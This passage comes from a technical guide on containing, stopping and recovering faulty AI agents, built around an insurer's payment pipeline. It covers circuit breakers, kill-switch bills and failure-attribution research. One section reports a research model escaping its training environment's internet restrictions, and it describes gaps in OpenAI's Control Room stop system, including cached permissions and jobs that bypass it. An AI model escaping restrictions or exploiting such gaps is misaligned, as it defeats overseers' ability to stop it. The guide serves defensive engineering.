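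Nearly all of this saving comes in the first five minutes, before anyone knows about the fault, so the cap has to be in force all the time. If the operator imposed it only after the alarm, it would affect just the last 35 seconds.

A permanent cap must be high enough for normal work. At 125 claims an hour, the agent may need slightly more than two payments a minute, so a backlog would slowly build up under a cap of two. A cap of three would avoid this and still limit the loss to about 25,000.

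Detecting the fault a minute sooner would save 12 payments, or 18,000, while even an instant stop would save only seven, or 10,500.

The cap should apply to the bank account and not to each agent, because an agent that starts five sub-agents would otherwise get five more allowances. The insurer also needs to limit the total amount paid, since a single payment of 500,000 complies with any limit on the number of payments.

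### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a small program between a component and whatever calls it. It cuts the connection automatically when the component fails too often, and tests from time to time whether it has recovered. The name comes from the electrical device, and stock exchanges also use it for market-wide trading halts. In the claims pipeline, a breaker between the orchestrating program and the fraud-check agent might work like this:

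| State | What happens to a request | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and records whether it succeeded | Five failures among the last 20 requests open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker rejects it immediately | After 60 seconds the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets single test requests through and rejects the rest | Five successes in a row close it, and one failure opens it again |

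Without a breaker, every claim would wait for the full timeout before failing, and repeated attempts could overload an agent that was about to recover. An open breaker rejects the call immediately. The orchestrating program can then queue the claim, but must not treat the rejection as a clearance.

Like any alarm, the breaker's trip condition must balance false alarms against missed faults. If a healthy agent fails on 2 percent of requests, independently, a group of 20 requests contains five or more failures about 0.004 percent of the time. Lowering the limit from five failures to three raises this to 0.7 percent, and the breaker would often trip needlessly. The limit of five still catches a serious breakdown, because if half of all requests fail, a group of 20 contains at least five failures 99 percent of the time.

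The reset condition matters just as much. If the agent still fails half the time, a breaker that closes after one success will close too early in half of attempts. Requiring five successes in a row reduces this to 3 percent. But an agent that gets 5 percent of its answers wrong would pass five tests 77 percent of the time, and catching it with 95 percent probability would take about 60 tests. A circuit breaker is therefore a good defence against breakdowns but not against partial failure.

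A conventional program usually reports an error when it fails, and the breaker can count these reports. Agents built on language models often fail without reporting an error, so the breaker has to count schema violations, broken sequence rules and similar findings from other detectors. Tests of the payment agent in the half-open state should use invented claims with known answers, sent to a test account, because a failed test with a real claim would result in a wrong payment.

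### Handing control to a simpler component

A circuit breaker reacts after several failures, which is too late if the first failure can kill someone. Runtime assurance acts before the failure. A complex component performs the task, a simple monitor checks whether the system can still recover, and a simple, verified fallback takes over just before recovery becomes impossible. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, is based on the same principle.

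In a shuttle, the complex component might be a planning program that uses machine learning, and the fallback a short program that only brakes. Several times a second, the following happens:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as "continue at 8 metres per second".
2. The monitor predicts where the shuttle will be at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still stop the shuttle safely from there.
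4. If so, the shuttle carries out the command. If not, a switch gives control to the fallback immediately.
5. The planner gets control back only when there is a comfortable margin again, since control could otherwise jump back and forth.

The engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, not the planner, which may be impossible to prove safe if it learned its behaviour from data.

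The point of handover depends on what the fallback can do. If the shuttle moves at speed *v*, the fallback brakes with deceleration *a*, and *t* seconds pass between the last successful check and the start of braking, the shuttle needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

At 8 metres per second with a delay of 0.4 seconds, the results for a stationary obstacle are:

| What the fallback can do | Latest handover |
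|---|---|
| Brake at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road | 9.6 metres before the obstacle |
| Brake at 2.5 on a wet road | 16 metres |
| Brake at 1.5 so that standing passengers don't fall | 24.5 metres |

If the engineers set the boundary at 9.6 metres and it then rains, the fallback takes over at the boundary as designed, but the shuttle still hits the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second, about 20 kilometres per hour. Using a 24.5-metre boundary in all conditions would be safe but would constantly interrupt the planner in a busy street. A better fallback, such as one that can also steer around an obstacle, would let the planner drive more freely.

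The insurer can calculate a boundary in the same way for the slower bank, which executes each transfer after four hours. If a fault affects every transfer, the agent sends 125 faulty ones an hour. This example assumes that the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds, and that the staff then cancel 60 transfers an hour, oldest first. The bank executes the last faulty transfer four hours after the alarm, so the staff can cancel 240 in time. The agent sends that many in about 1.9 hours, so the alarm must sound within that time of the fault for the staff to cancel them all. If the staff could cancel 120 an hour, the limit would be about 3.8 hours.

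Runtime assurance relies on correct measurements. If a faulty range sensor overstates the distance to a pedestrian, the monitor will not intervene. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor or a vote among several sensors. The fallback can also develop a fault while idle, and unless the operator tests it regularly, nobody will notice until the shuttle needs it.

### When no safe state exists

Stopping a component does not stop the process it was controlling. A drone that switches off its motors falls, a ventilator that shuts down leaves a patient without air, and a shuttle that stops on a level crossing stays in the path of the train. In each case, stopping is itself an unsafe control action, and such stops have caused accidents with vehicles and machines.

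The operator should compare the risk of stopping with the risk of carrying on. Suppose a shuttle on a level crossing detects a possible fault in its planner. It needs four more seconds to clear the tracks, and the engineers estimate a 1 percent chance that the planner will cause a collision in that time. If the shuttle stops instead, staff will need ten minutes to move it, and there is a 20 percent chance that a train will arrive first. Continuing is much safer. Once the shuttle has cleared the crossing, it should stop, because it is no longer in the path of a train.

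Designers can respond in three ways. They can create a safe state, as when a crane's brake grips the load if the power fails. They can delay the stop until the system reaches a safe place. Or they can keep a minimal service running, as when a ventilator falls back to a fixed breathing rate. If none of these is possible, the faulty component has to keep control until something else can take over, which is a strong reason to have a tested fallback before the system goes into service.

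Software can also lack a safe state. If the insurer stops its pipeline after the orchestrating program has closed a claim but before the payment agent has paid it, the claim looks settled but the claimant receives nothing. The insurer can avoid this by allowing a stop only between complete steps, or by recording each unfinished step so that somebody can complete it later.

### Why a stop can be incomplete

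An operator who has stopped the payment agent may still see money leaving the account. There are three common reasons:

- The agent has started sub-agents that continue to work without it. Programmers call these orphans.
- The agent's credentials, meaning the passwords or digital keys that give it access to other systems, still work, and a sub-agent or an attacker may have a copy.
- The agent has already sent instructions that the bank has yet to execute.

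The remedy for orphans is recursive shutdown, which stops an agent together with everything it has started, directly or indirectly. If the operator stops the sub-agents one at a time, their parent may treat this as a malfunction and start replacements, but if the operator stops the parent first, the only list of its sub-agents may disappear with it. It is safer to give every sub-agent the identifier of the original task when it starts, and to keep the list outside the agents. The operator first blocks the creation of new agents under that identifier, then refuses all requests from existing ones, and finally checks the list for any that are still running.

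Recursive shutdown stops only the insurer's own agents. If one of them has asked a garage's agent to order a new door, the insurer can only withdraw the request.

Time limits on credentials can stop orphans that the operator has overlooked. In his interview with IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. If the payment agent's credentials last ten minutes and nobody renews them after the stop, an orphan can continue for ten minutes at most and five on average. At 12 payments a minute, it would make an average of 60 payments, worth 90,000 in total. One-minute credentials would cut the average to six payments, but the agent would have to renew them every minute, and any interruption in the renewal service would halt its work.

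The most reliable place to cut off access is the system that receives the instructions. If the bank refuses everything that arrives with the payment agent's credentials, the block works however many copies exist and whichever sub-agent is using them. The insurer must agree on this block with the bank in advance and test how long it takes, because some systems accept a digital key until it expires without checking whether its owner has withdrawn it. The bank can also cancel transfers that are still in its queue.

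### OpenAI's Control Room

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI found a way past the internet restrictions in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At 12 payments a minute, the insurer's faulty agent would have sent 1,800 payments in that time, worth 2.7 million.

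In November the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping such runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Control Room gives each research job an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system reports its identifier to Control Room, which then refuses all further requests from that job.

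The 35-second delay comes from a cache. There are so many requests that checking each one with Control Room would be slow, so the system stores recent permissions for a short time, and a stopped job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do, which took up most of the two and a half hours in September.

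The design avoids several causes of incomplete shutdown. OpenAI placed the check in the inference engine because the code of individual research jobs varies and changes often, so a stop doesn't depend on the job's code. A stop also covers every model that works under the same identifier. But it cuts off only the model, and CIOL points out that the rest of the job may keep running. If the insurer's payment agent had already written and started a program to make 40 transfers, this kind of stop would not prevent them.

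A central check also does not stop jobs that bypass it. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks every request until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where a pause wastes time and money but rarely endangers anyone. If a fleet of shuttles needed a central server's permission for every movement, the same rule would stop them all at once when the server broke down, possibly leaving one on a level crossing. The shuttles would need a local fallback that could drive them to a safe place without permission.

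There is little evidence yet of how well Control Room works. The 35-second figure is the company's own, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### The dispute over kill switches

Politicians in the United States and Britain argued for much of 2026 about whether the law should require a "kill switch" for AI. They used the term variously to mean a company's ability to stop its own model, a government's power to order a stop, or a power to close data centres.

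The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the model's output, block individual users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after an incident, such as an AI system interfering with a shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

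Despite its title, the bill provides for graduated responses. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to a backup system. Lieu argues that the government lacked such options in June, when an export control directive from the Commerce Department led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. In his view, officials could only do nothing or cause a shutdown that affected users around the world.

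A simpler Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that a broad requirement might cover even software that analyses drug prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a delay.

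Under the House bill's definitions, a small maker of prescription software would not have to build a kill switch. But if the software ran on a large company's model, it would stop working whenever that model was stopped. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the paragraph on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident and doesn't mention the harm that stopping the model might cause.

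A third American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, may matter more to companies that use agents. Two members of the House announced it in September, and it would ask NIST to develop guidelines for finding agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An organisation needs this information before it can stop agents selectively.

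In Britain, the proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would receive as much warning as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power in the House of Lords.

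The government rejected the idea on 11 September, before Parliament had voted on it. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). In October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

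The government's objection is strong against a national switch for models that run abroad, but much weaker against requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems, wherever they run. It also does not cover what should happen when a dangerous system runs in a British data centre, the case Sobel's amendment addressed.

*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of models and agents, so shutting them all down because of one would do more damage than the incident. It recommends instead withdrawing the single agent's credentials and keeping a map of dependencies. This is good advice for most incidents, but it requires the organisation to know which agent is at fault and which credentials that agent holds. In the worst incidents the organisation may know neither,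 which leaves a complete stop as the only option.

These laws would do little for the insurer when its payment agent goes wrong, because an order that requires three parts of the government to consult each other will not arrive within five minutes, and the insurer can stop the agent itself. But if the authorities used them to order the insurer's provider to shut down the rented model, all four agents would fail at once, as they would if the provider went bankrupt or had a long power cut. The insurer therefore needs a fallback that doesn't use that model, even if it is only a group of employees who know how to pay the most urgent claims by hand.

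## Tracing the cause, repairing the damage and returning to service

Once the insurer has stopped its payment agent, the agent can't misdirect any more money, but it has already sent some to the wrong accounts, and employees are paying urgent claims by hand. Before the insurer restarts the agent, someone has to find the cause, correct the payments and check that the fix works.

### What the log must contain

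To trace a wrong payment, an investigator follows it back from the bank through every handoff. That requires five kinds of entry in the log:

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Payment agent, copy 2, with its model version and instructions | Which other payments may have the same fault? |
| Principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for | The claims manager whose authority the agent used | Who authorised the payment? |
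| Inputs | The full claim record and the attached letter | Did the agent receive bad information or misuse good information? |
| Handoffs | Version 3 of the record, from the assessment agent at 10:42 | Where did the wrong value first appear? |
| Tool results | The bank's reply, with a transfer number | Did the action take effect? |

The harness should write these entries, not the agent, because an agent's later explanation of why it chose an account is new text that may have little to do with what happened.

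Tracing can still fail for three reasons. First, the record may be incomplete. If the harness stored only a summary of the attached letter, nobody can check the letter for a hidden instruction, and only better logging can solve this problem. Second, the record may be complete but leave the decisive step unclear, because a long run contains several mistakes and some of them are harmless. The investigator then needs a method of diagnosis. Third, the harm may have no single cause, as when one agent wrote an amount in cents and the next read it as euros. In that case, the developers have to change how the agents work together.

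### Finding the smallest explanation

Model-based diagnosis compares what happened with what would have happened if every component had worked. Raymond Reiter set out its logic in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987).

Suppose a garage bill is for 840, but the bank statement shows a payment of 84,000. The fraud-check agent, which reads the same claim record as the assessment agent, also gives the amount as 84,000 in its report. The investigator can draw two conclusions:

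- If the intake, assessment and payment agents had all worked, the payment would have been 840. At least one of these three is faulty.
- If the intake and fraud-check agents had both worked, the report would say 840. At least one of these two is faulty.

Reiter calls each of these groups a conflict set. A diagnosis is a set of components that includes at least one member of every conflict set and would no longer do so if any component were removed. This case has three possible diagnoses: the intake agent alone, the fraud-check and assessment agents together, or the fraud-check and payment agents together.

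The diagnoses also show what to check next, starting with the claim record. If the record shows 84,000, the intake agent is faulty, and its error explains everything else. If it shows 840, the intake agent is not at fault and two other agents must have failed. The amount the assessment agent approved then shows which two.

If each agent fails independently on 1 percent of claims, the intake agent alone is about 50 times as likely an explanation as the two pairs combined. But if the fraud-check and assessment agents run on the same model and both misread the same record on 0.5 percent of claims, the intake agent is only about twice as likely. An investigator who always prefers the simplest explanation will therefore overlook common-cause failures.

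The method depends on a model of correct behaviour. Nobody can write one for everything a language model does, but partial rules, such as that the amount in the record must equal the sum of the invoice lines, are enough to produce conflict sets. Mistakes in the specifications are harder to find. If one agent is specified to write cents and the next to read euros, the overpayment matches the behaviour predicted from the specifications, so there is no conflict and no diagnosis. To find such mistakes, the investigator has to list the handoff format as a component that can be faulty.

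### How well language models find the decisive step

Reading logs by hand to find the cause of a failure is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions using web pages and files. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

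An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest is considered decisive. Every failure therefore has one decisive error, even where choosing one is artificial. In the case of cents and euros, correcting either agent's error would have prevented the overpayment, so the intake agent gets the blame only because it acted first.

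The exact wording also matters when a run contains two independent errors. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which would also remove the second error. Other researchers let the run continue after the correction. The second error may then still ruin the run, so that no single correction is decisive.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Going step by step was best for finding the faulty step, with an accuracy of 14.2 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for random guessing. Two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were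 not consistently better.

The best results since then come from methods that reconstruct how information moved between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the visible failure and traces back every piece of information that contributed to it. A language model then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These steps leave at most four candidate causes, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

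The table shows results for methods that were not given the task's correct answer. The long logs have up to 130 steps and come from one carefully designed system, while the short ones have at most 10 and come from automatically generated teams. The scores for *FALAT* (2026), another method that traces dependencies, come from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
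|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025, GPT-4o, whole log | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025, GPT-4o, step by step | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | 73% | 29% | 60% | 38% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026, GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

This is real progress, but the newest methods differ little in accuracy. Liao and colleagues claim the best step accuracy so far, but on the 58 long logs their method found the decisive step in only two more failures than CHIEF, the previous best. Newer models did not help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, the same method found only 25 to 29 percent of the decisive steps in long logs and about 40 percent in short ones.

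Knowing where information came from does not show which agent got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. The paper's method therefore selects the most relevant handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent in each one used its source faithfully. Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, it found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did by reading the whole log. Information about dependencies alone gave mixed results, and most of the consistent improvement came from checking the handoffs.

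Many of these runs belong to Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark that does not rely on experts' opinions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers injected an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs still have several acceptable answers. Injected errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

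The insurer can use such a tool to decide where an investigator should start reading, but should not let it trigger repairs, because on long logs it picks the wrong step two times out of three. The tools are more reliable for statistics across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite many mistakes in individual cases.

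Rerunning the task is a stronger test of a suspected cause. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, corrects the step and lets the agents continue, with a simulation in place of the bank. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one success is weak evidence. If the uncorrected system fails on this claim in 60 percent of reruns, it would succeed four times in a row only 2.6 percent of the time.

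### Rollback and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback restores it. The right checkpoint is the last one before the fault began, which may be earlier than the last one before the alarm. It also has to cover all the agents together. If the insurer returns only the assessment agent to its nine o'clock state, the payment agent will hold approvals that the assessment agent has no record of. The checkpoint should also include the agents' memories, because an agent acting on a false memory can put the error back into a corrected database.

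Rollback is dangerous when it restores the system but doesn't undo the system's effects on the outside world. A payment agent restored to its nine o'clock state has no record of the transfers it sent at ten and may send them again. The insurer must compare the restored state with the bank's records before the agent does anything.

For actions that a system cannot simply erase, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long transaction in a database into steps and gave each one a compensating action:

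| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve the money | Release it |
| Mark the claim as settled | Reopen it |
| Order the transfer | Cancel it or ask for the money back |
| Inform the claimant | Send a correction |

If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for all completed steps in reverse order. For instance, when the bank rejects a transfer, the insurer's program reopens the claim and then releases the money. The system therefore either completes the whole task or offsets every completed step.

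Offsetting a step doesn't undo all its effects. The claimant may already have read the first letter and ordered a new car. The program should therefore leave the steps that are hardest to offset until as late as possible. Sometimes it is better to complete the remaining steps than to offset the earlier ones. If only the letter to the claimant fails, the program should send it again rather than reclaim a correct payment.

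A compensating action can itself fail, so refund requests need unique numbers too, which let the program repeat them safely.

### Repairing forty wrong payments

Suppose the investigation finds 40 payments of 1,500 each that were directed to the wrong accounts. The bank has not yet executed 25 of them. Another 10 have settled, but the recipients still have the money. The recipients of the last 5 have emptied and closed their accounts.

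| Payments | What the insurer does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pending | Cancels them, oldest first | 37,500 stopped |
| 10 settled and recoverable | Asks the bank and the recipients to return the money | 15,000 to recover |
| 5 beyond recall | Records a loss | 7,500 lost |

The pending payments have a deadline, so the staff should cancel them before anyone looks for the cause. At 60 cancellations an hour, this takes 25 minutes. A request to cancel may come too late, so if the bank replies that it has already executed a transfer, that payment moves to the second group.

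The insurer still owes the 40 claimants 60,000 in total, and they shouldn't have to wait until it has recovered the misdirected payments. Staff or a simple program should send the new transfers, since the payment agent may still be faulty. The sequence rule that prevents double payments would block these transfers, because the claims are already recorded as paid. The insurer needs to keep the rule on and record each wrong payment as misdirected, which makes the claim payable again.

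The loss is 7,500 if all 10 recoveries succeed and 10,500 if two recipients refuse to repay. The repair is complete when each of the 40 claimants has received 1,500 and the insurer has accounted for each wrong payment as cancelled, recovered or lost. The staff should also check all other payments made since the fault began against their claim records, because the fault may have affected more than these 40 claimants.

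### When later agents can repair an error themselves

Some errors disappear without a rollback because a later agent works out the right value again. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied what makes this possible. They gave 120 school maths problems with awkward numbers to a pipeline of four agents, which in turn extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. In the basic setup, each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's output. They inserted a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output, and varied how many of the later agents could also see the original problem.

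Retention is the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy of the same arrangement without it. On three of the four models tested, retention was between 23 and 37 percent when no later agent could see the problem, and about 70 percent when all three later agents could. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault rose from 21 to 60 percent. On the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the pipeline worked so poorly that the fault made no detectable difference.

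Longer prompts don't explain the gain, because retention with Qwen3-14B fell to 22 percent when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Almost all of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first agent after the fault, which added about 60 tokens to the 918 that the pipeline used per problem. Passing on the full history of agents' outputs was no substitute, because the history contained the error but not the original problem.

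The same applies to an agent that inspects the others' work. In an exploratory comparison, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that could see the problem than with one that could not. The inspector without the problem changed no results on two models and lowered the accuracy of a healthy pipeline by 13 and 19 points on the other two. The Inspector that Huang and colleagues had found so effective could see the chat history, which, as Bu and colleagues point out, gave it access to the problem.

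The insurer would apply this by passing the original invoice to the assessment agent along with the claim record. This won't help if the invoice is wrong or if both agents misread it in the same way. The experiment also used only one kind of fault and problems with a single right answer. Without a fault, a single model call was more accurate than the four-stage pipeline on three of the four models, so some pipelines may not be worth repairing.

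### Replacing agents and letting them return

A partial failure takes time to confirm, so *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) protects the current task at once and assesses the agent later. A neighbouring agent scores every output. If the score is low or uncertain, two agents review the output together and produce a replacement if they reject it. A program also compares each agent's recent scores with those of its peers on the same kind of task, and marks the agent as normal, watched or isolated. Watched agents continue to work, but two reviewers check everything they produce.

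To test the design, the researchers used six agents and secretly replaced the model behind two of them with a much weaker one. On reasoning, maths and knowledge questions, the system got 83.9 percent right and used 51,000 tokens per task. The best competing system, Symphony, got 80.7 percent right with 115,000 tokens. Two other systems used fewer tokens, 43,000 and 48,000, but got only 56 and 65 percent right.

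In another test, the two agents failed at different times and later recovered. MeshHeal isolated them after 8 and 12 tasks on average. An isolated agent normally provides no evidence of recovery because it gets no work, so after every 10 tasks the system could give it one real task and have two reviewers check the result. The agents returned to normal work about 45 tasks after getting their original models back, and none returned too early in any of the five runs. Overall accuracy after the first failure was almost the same as Symphony's (81.2 against 80.6 percent), so MeshHeal's advantage in this test was mainly its lower cost.

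Comparing agents with their peers works well when a minority fails. In one test, a fixed score threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while peer comparison isolated none. But if the insurer's provider updates the model behind all four agents and they get worse together, they will still resemble each other. The insurer needs to test them on claims with known answers to notice the decline.

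*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) replaces a faulty agent instead of waiting for it to recover. A small program beside each agent intercepts its messages, and other agents check its output against the requirements of its role. If the agent doesn't answer in time or keeps failing these reviews, a separate "meta-agent" creates a new agent with a refined description of the same role. The other agents can continue without a new plan for the whole system.

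The researchers terminated agents at random and scrambled their instructions and outputs. With all three disturbances at once, MA-Mesh completed 49.8 percent of web development tasks, compared with 59.7 percent under normal conditions. It completed 4.1 percent without agent replacement and 17.6 percent without reviews by other agents. Averaged over four benchmarks and all types of disturbance, MA-Mesh was 32.5 percentage points more accurate than a system with Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the Challenger and Inspector correct messages, which cannot bring back a terminated agent.

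A fresh copy fixes these faults only because the agents' shared model was sound. Lee and colleagues also assume that the intercepting programs and the meta-agent never fail, so an operator would have to protect those by other means.

Comparing such methods requires a measure of recovery time. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts "mean time to recovery" from engineering to agents by adding up the time taken to detect a fault, decide on a response and carry it out. In 200 simulated runs, the median recovery time was 6.2 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.5 seconds, making a new plan 5.9, rollback 7.0 and human approval 12.2. These figures illustrate the measure but don't show how fast real systems recover, because Or set the delays in the simulation. Human approval, for example, will take far longer than 12 seconds if the reviewer is busy.

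The paper also misreads one of its own results. Or reports an average of 6.73 seconds between faults and concludes that recovery took up roughly 8 percent of the running time. By the paper's formula, the share of time in normal operation is:

6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 0.52

The system spent almost half of its time recovering and at least 8 percent in normal operation.

An operator measuring recovery time should start the clock when the fault begins. If the intake agent starts misreading invoices at nine, the alarm comes at noon and the repair is finished at one, recovery took four hours, not the one hour between alarm and repair. The clock should stop only when the agent's work is correct again, because an agent can restart quickly and still make errors.

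### When recovery spreads the fault

On 15 January 1990, switches returning to service disabled much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States. A switch in New York had a minor fault, took itself out of service for a few seconds and restarted. When it began sending calls again, its neighbours updated their records to show that it was back. The software AT&T had installed on its switches a month earlier contained a defect. If a second message from the recovering switch arrived during the update, within about a hundredth of a second of the first, it corrupted the neighbour's data. The neighbour then restarted too, and its return triggered the same defect in other switches.

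All 114 switches ran this software. The disturbance lasted about nine hours, and roughly half of all calls failed. Engineers stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages between switches.

This worked because such a disturbance grows only if each restart causes more than one other restart on average. Suppose a switch has 10 neighbours and its return to service has a 20 percent chance of disabling each of them. One restart then causes two more on average, those two cause four, and so on. If lighter traffic reduces the chance to 5 percent, each restart causes an average of only 0.5 others, and the disturbance dies out.

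The switches had followed a sensible procedure of detecting a fault, isolating themselves and restarting. The defect was in the code for handling a neighbour's return, which rarely runs and so gets little testing in normal operation.

Agents can disturb each other in similar ways. After the insurer's fraud-check agent has been out of service for four hours, 500 claims are waiting. If the orchestrating program releases them all at once, the payment agent may become so slow that repeated requests overload it. Releasing the backlog gradually and restarting one component at a time is safer. If 125 new claims arrive each hour and the insurer can process 150, it can work through 25 old claims an hour and clear the backlog in 20 hours.

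### Conditions for returning to service

A component that runs again may still be unfit for service. A circuit breaker can reconnect an agent after a few successful tests, but if the fault caused harm, the operator should require more than that.

Before returning an agent to service, its developers should know what caused the fault, or at least which cases it affects. If the payment agent copied account numbers from attached letters, the developers can remove the letters from its input and rerun the 40 claims. If they can't explain the fault but it occurred only in claims with attachments, the agent can go back to handling claims without them. If they know neither the cause nor the affected cases, a successful restart is little evidence of a repair, since the fault may still be present.

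The insurer should also test the monitor by feeding the 40 wrong payments to it again and checking that it raises an alarm for each one soon enough to stop the transfer. If the monitor missed some of them the first time, repairing only the agent leaves the insurer just as exposed to the next fault.

The agent should then start with limited duties. It might first prepare transfers that nobody sends, while staff compare them with the transfers they prepared themselves. Next it could send small payments that an employee has approved, and later send them without approval. A single wrong account number would return it to the first stage.

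The length of each stage depends on how rare a fault the insurer wants to rule out. If an agent handles *n* cases without a fault, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the agent's fault rate is below about 3 / *n*. To rule out a rate of 1 percent or more, the insurer needs 300 faultless payments, which takes 2.4 hours at 125 an hour. But only cases that could have triggered the old fault are evidence that it is fixed. If one claim in ten has an attachment, collecting 300 claims with attachments takes 24 hours.

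Performance on small payments is also weak evidence of performance on large ones. The insurer handles too few payments above 10,000 to collect 300 in a reasonable time, so it may decide to keep human approval for them permanently.

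## Organising people and organisations for an incident

During an incident, it must be clear who may stop an agent and who may return it to service. If the insurer's monitor reports at two in the morning that the payment agent is sending money to strangers, the employee on duty needs to know immediately whether she may cut off the agent's access to the bank, whom to wake, and what else will stop working if she does. An incident plan sets this out in advance.

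### What to settle beforehand

The plan starts with an inventory of agents. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on his work leading the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. He reports that AI systems create accounts, keys and other credentials that never appear in the company's records. When an attacker takes one over, nobody can tell what it gives access to or which part of the business will stop if it is revoked. Saul therefore wants each credential to have a human owner. The insurer's entry for the payment agent would list an owner and a deputy, the model version, the bank key and database account, the programs that depend on the agent, and the tested steps for cutting it off.

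Severity levels tell people how urgent an incident is and what they may do about it. The insurer should define them by effects, which are visible early, and not by causes:

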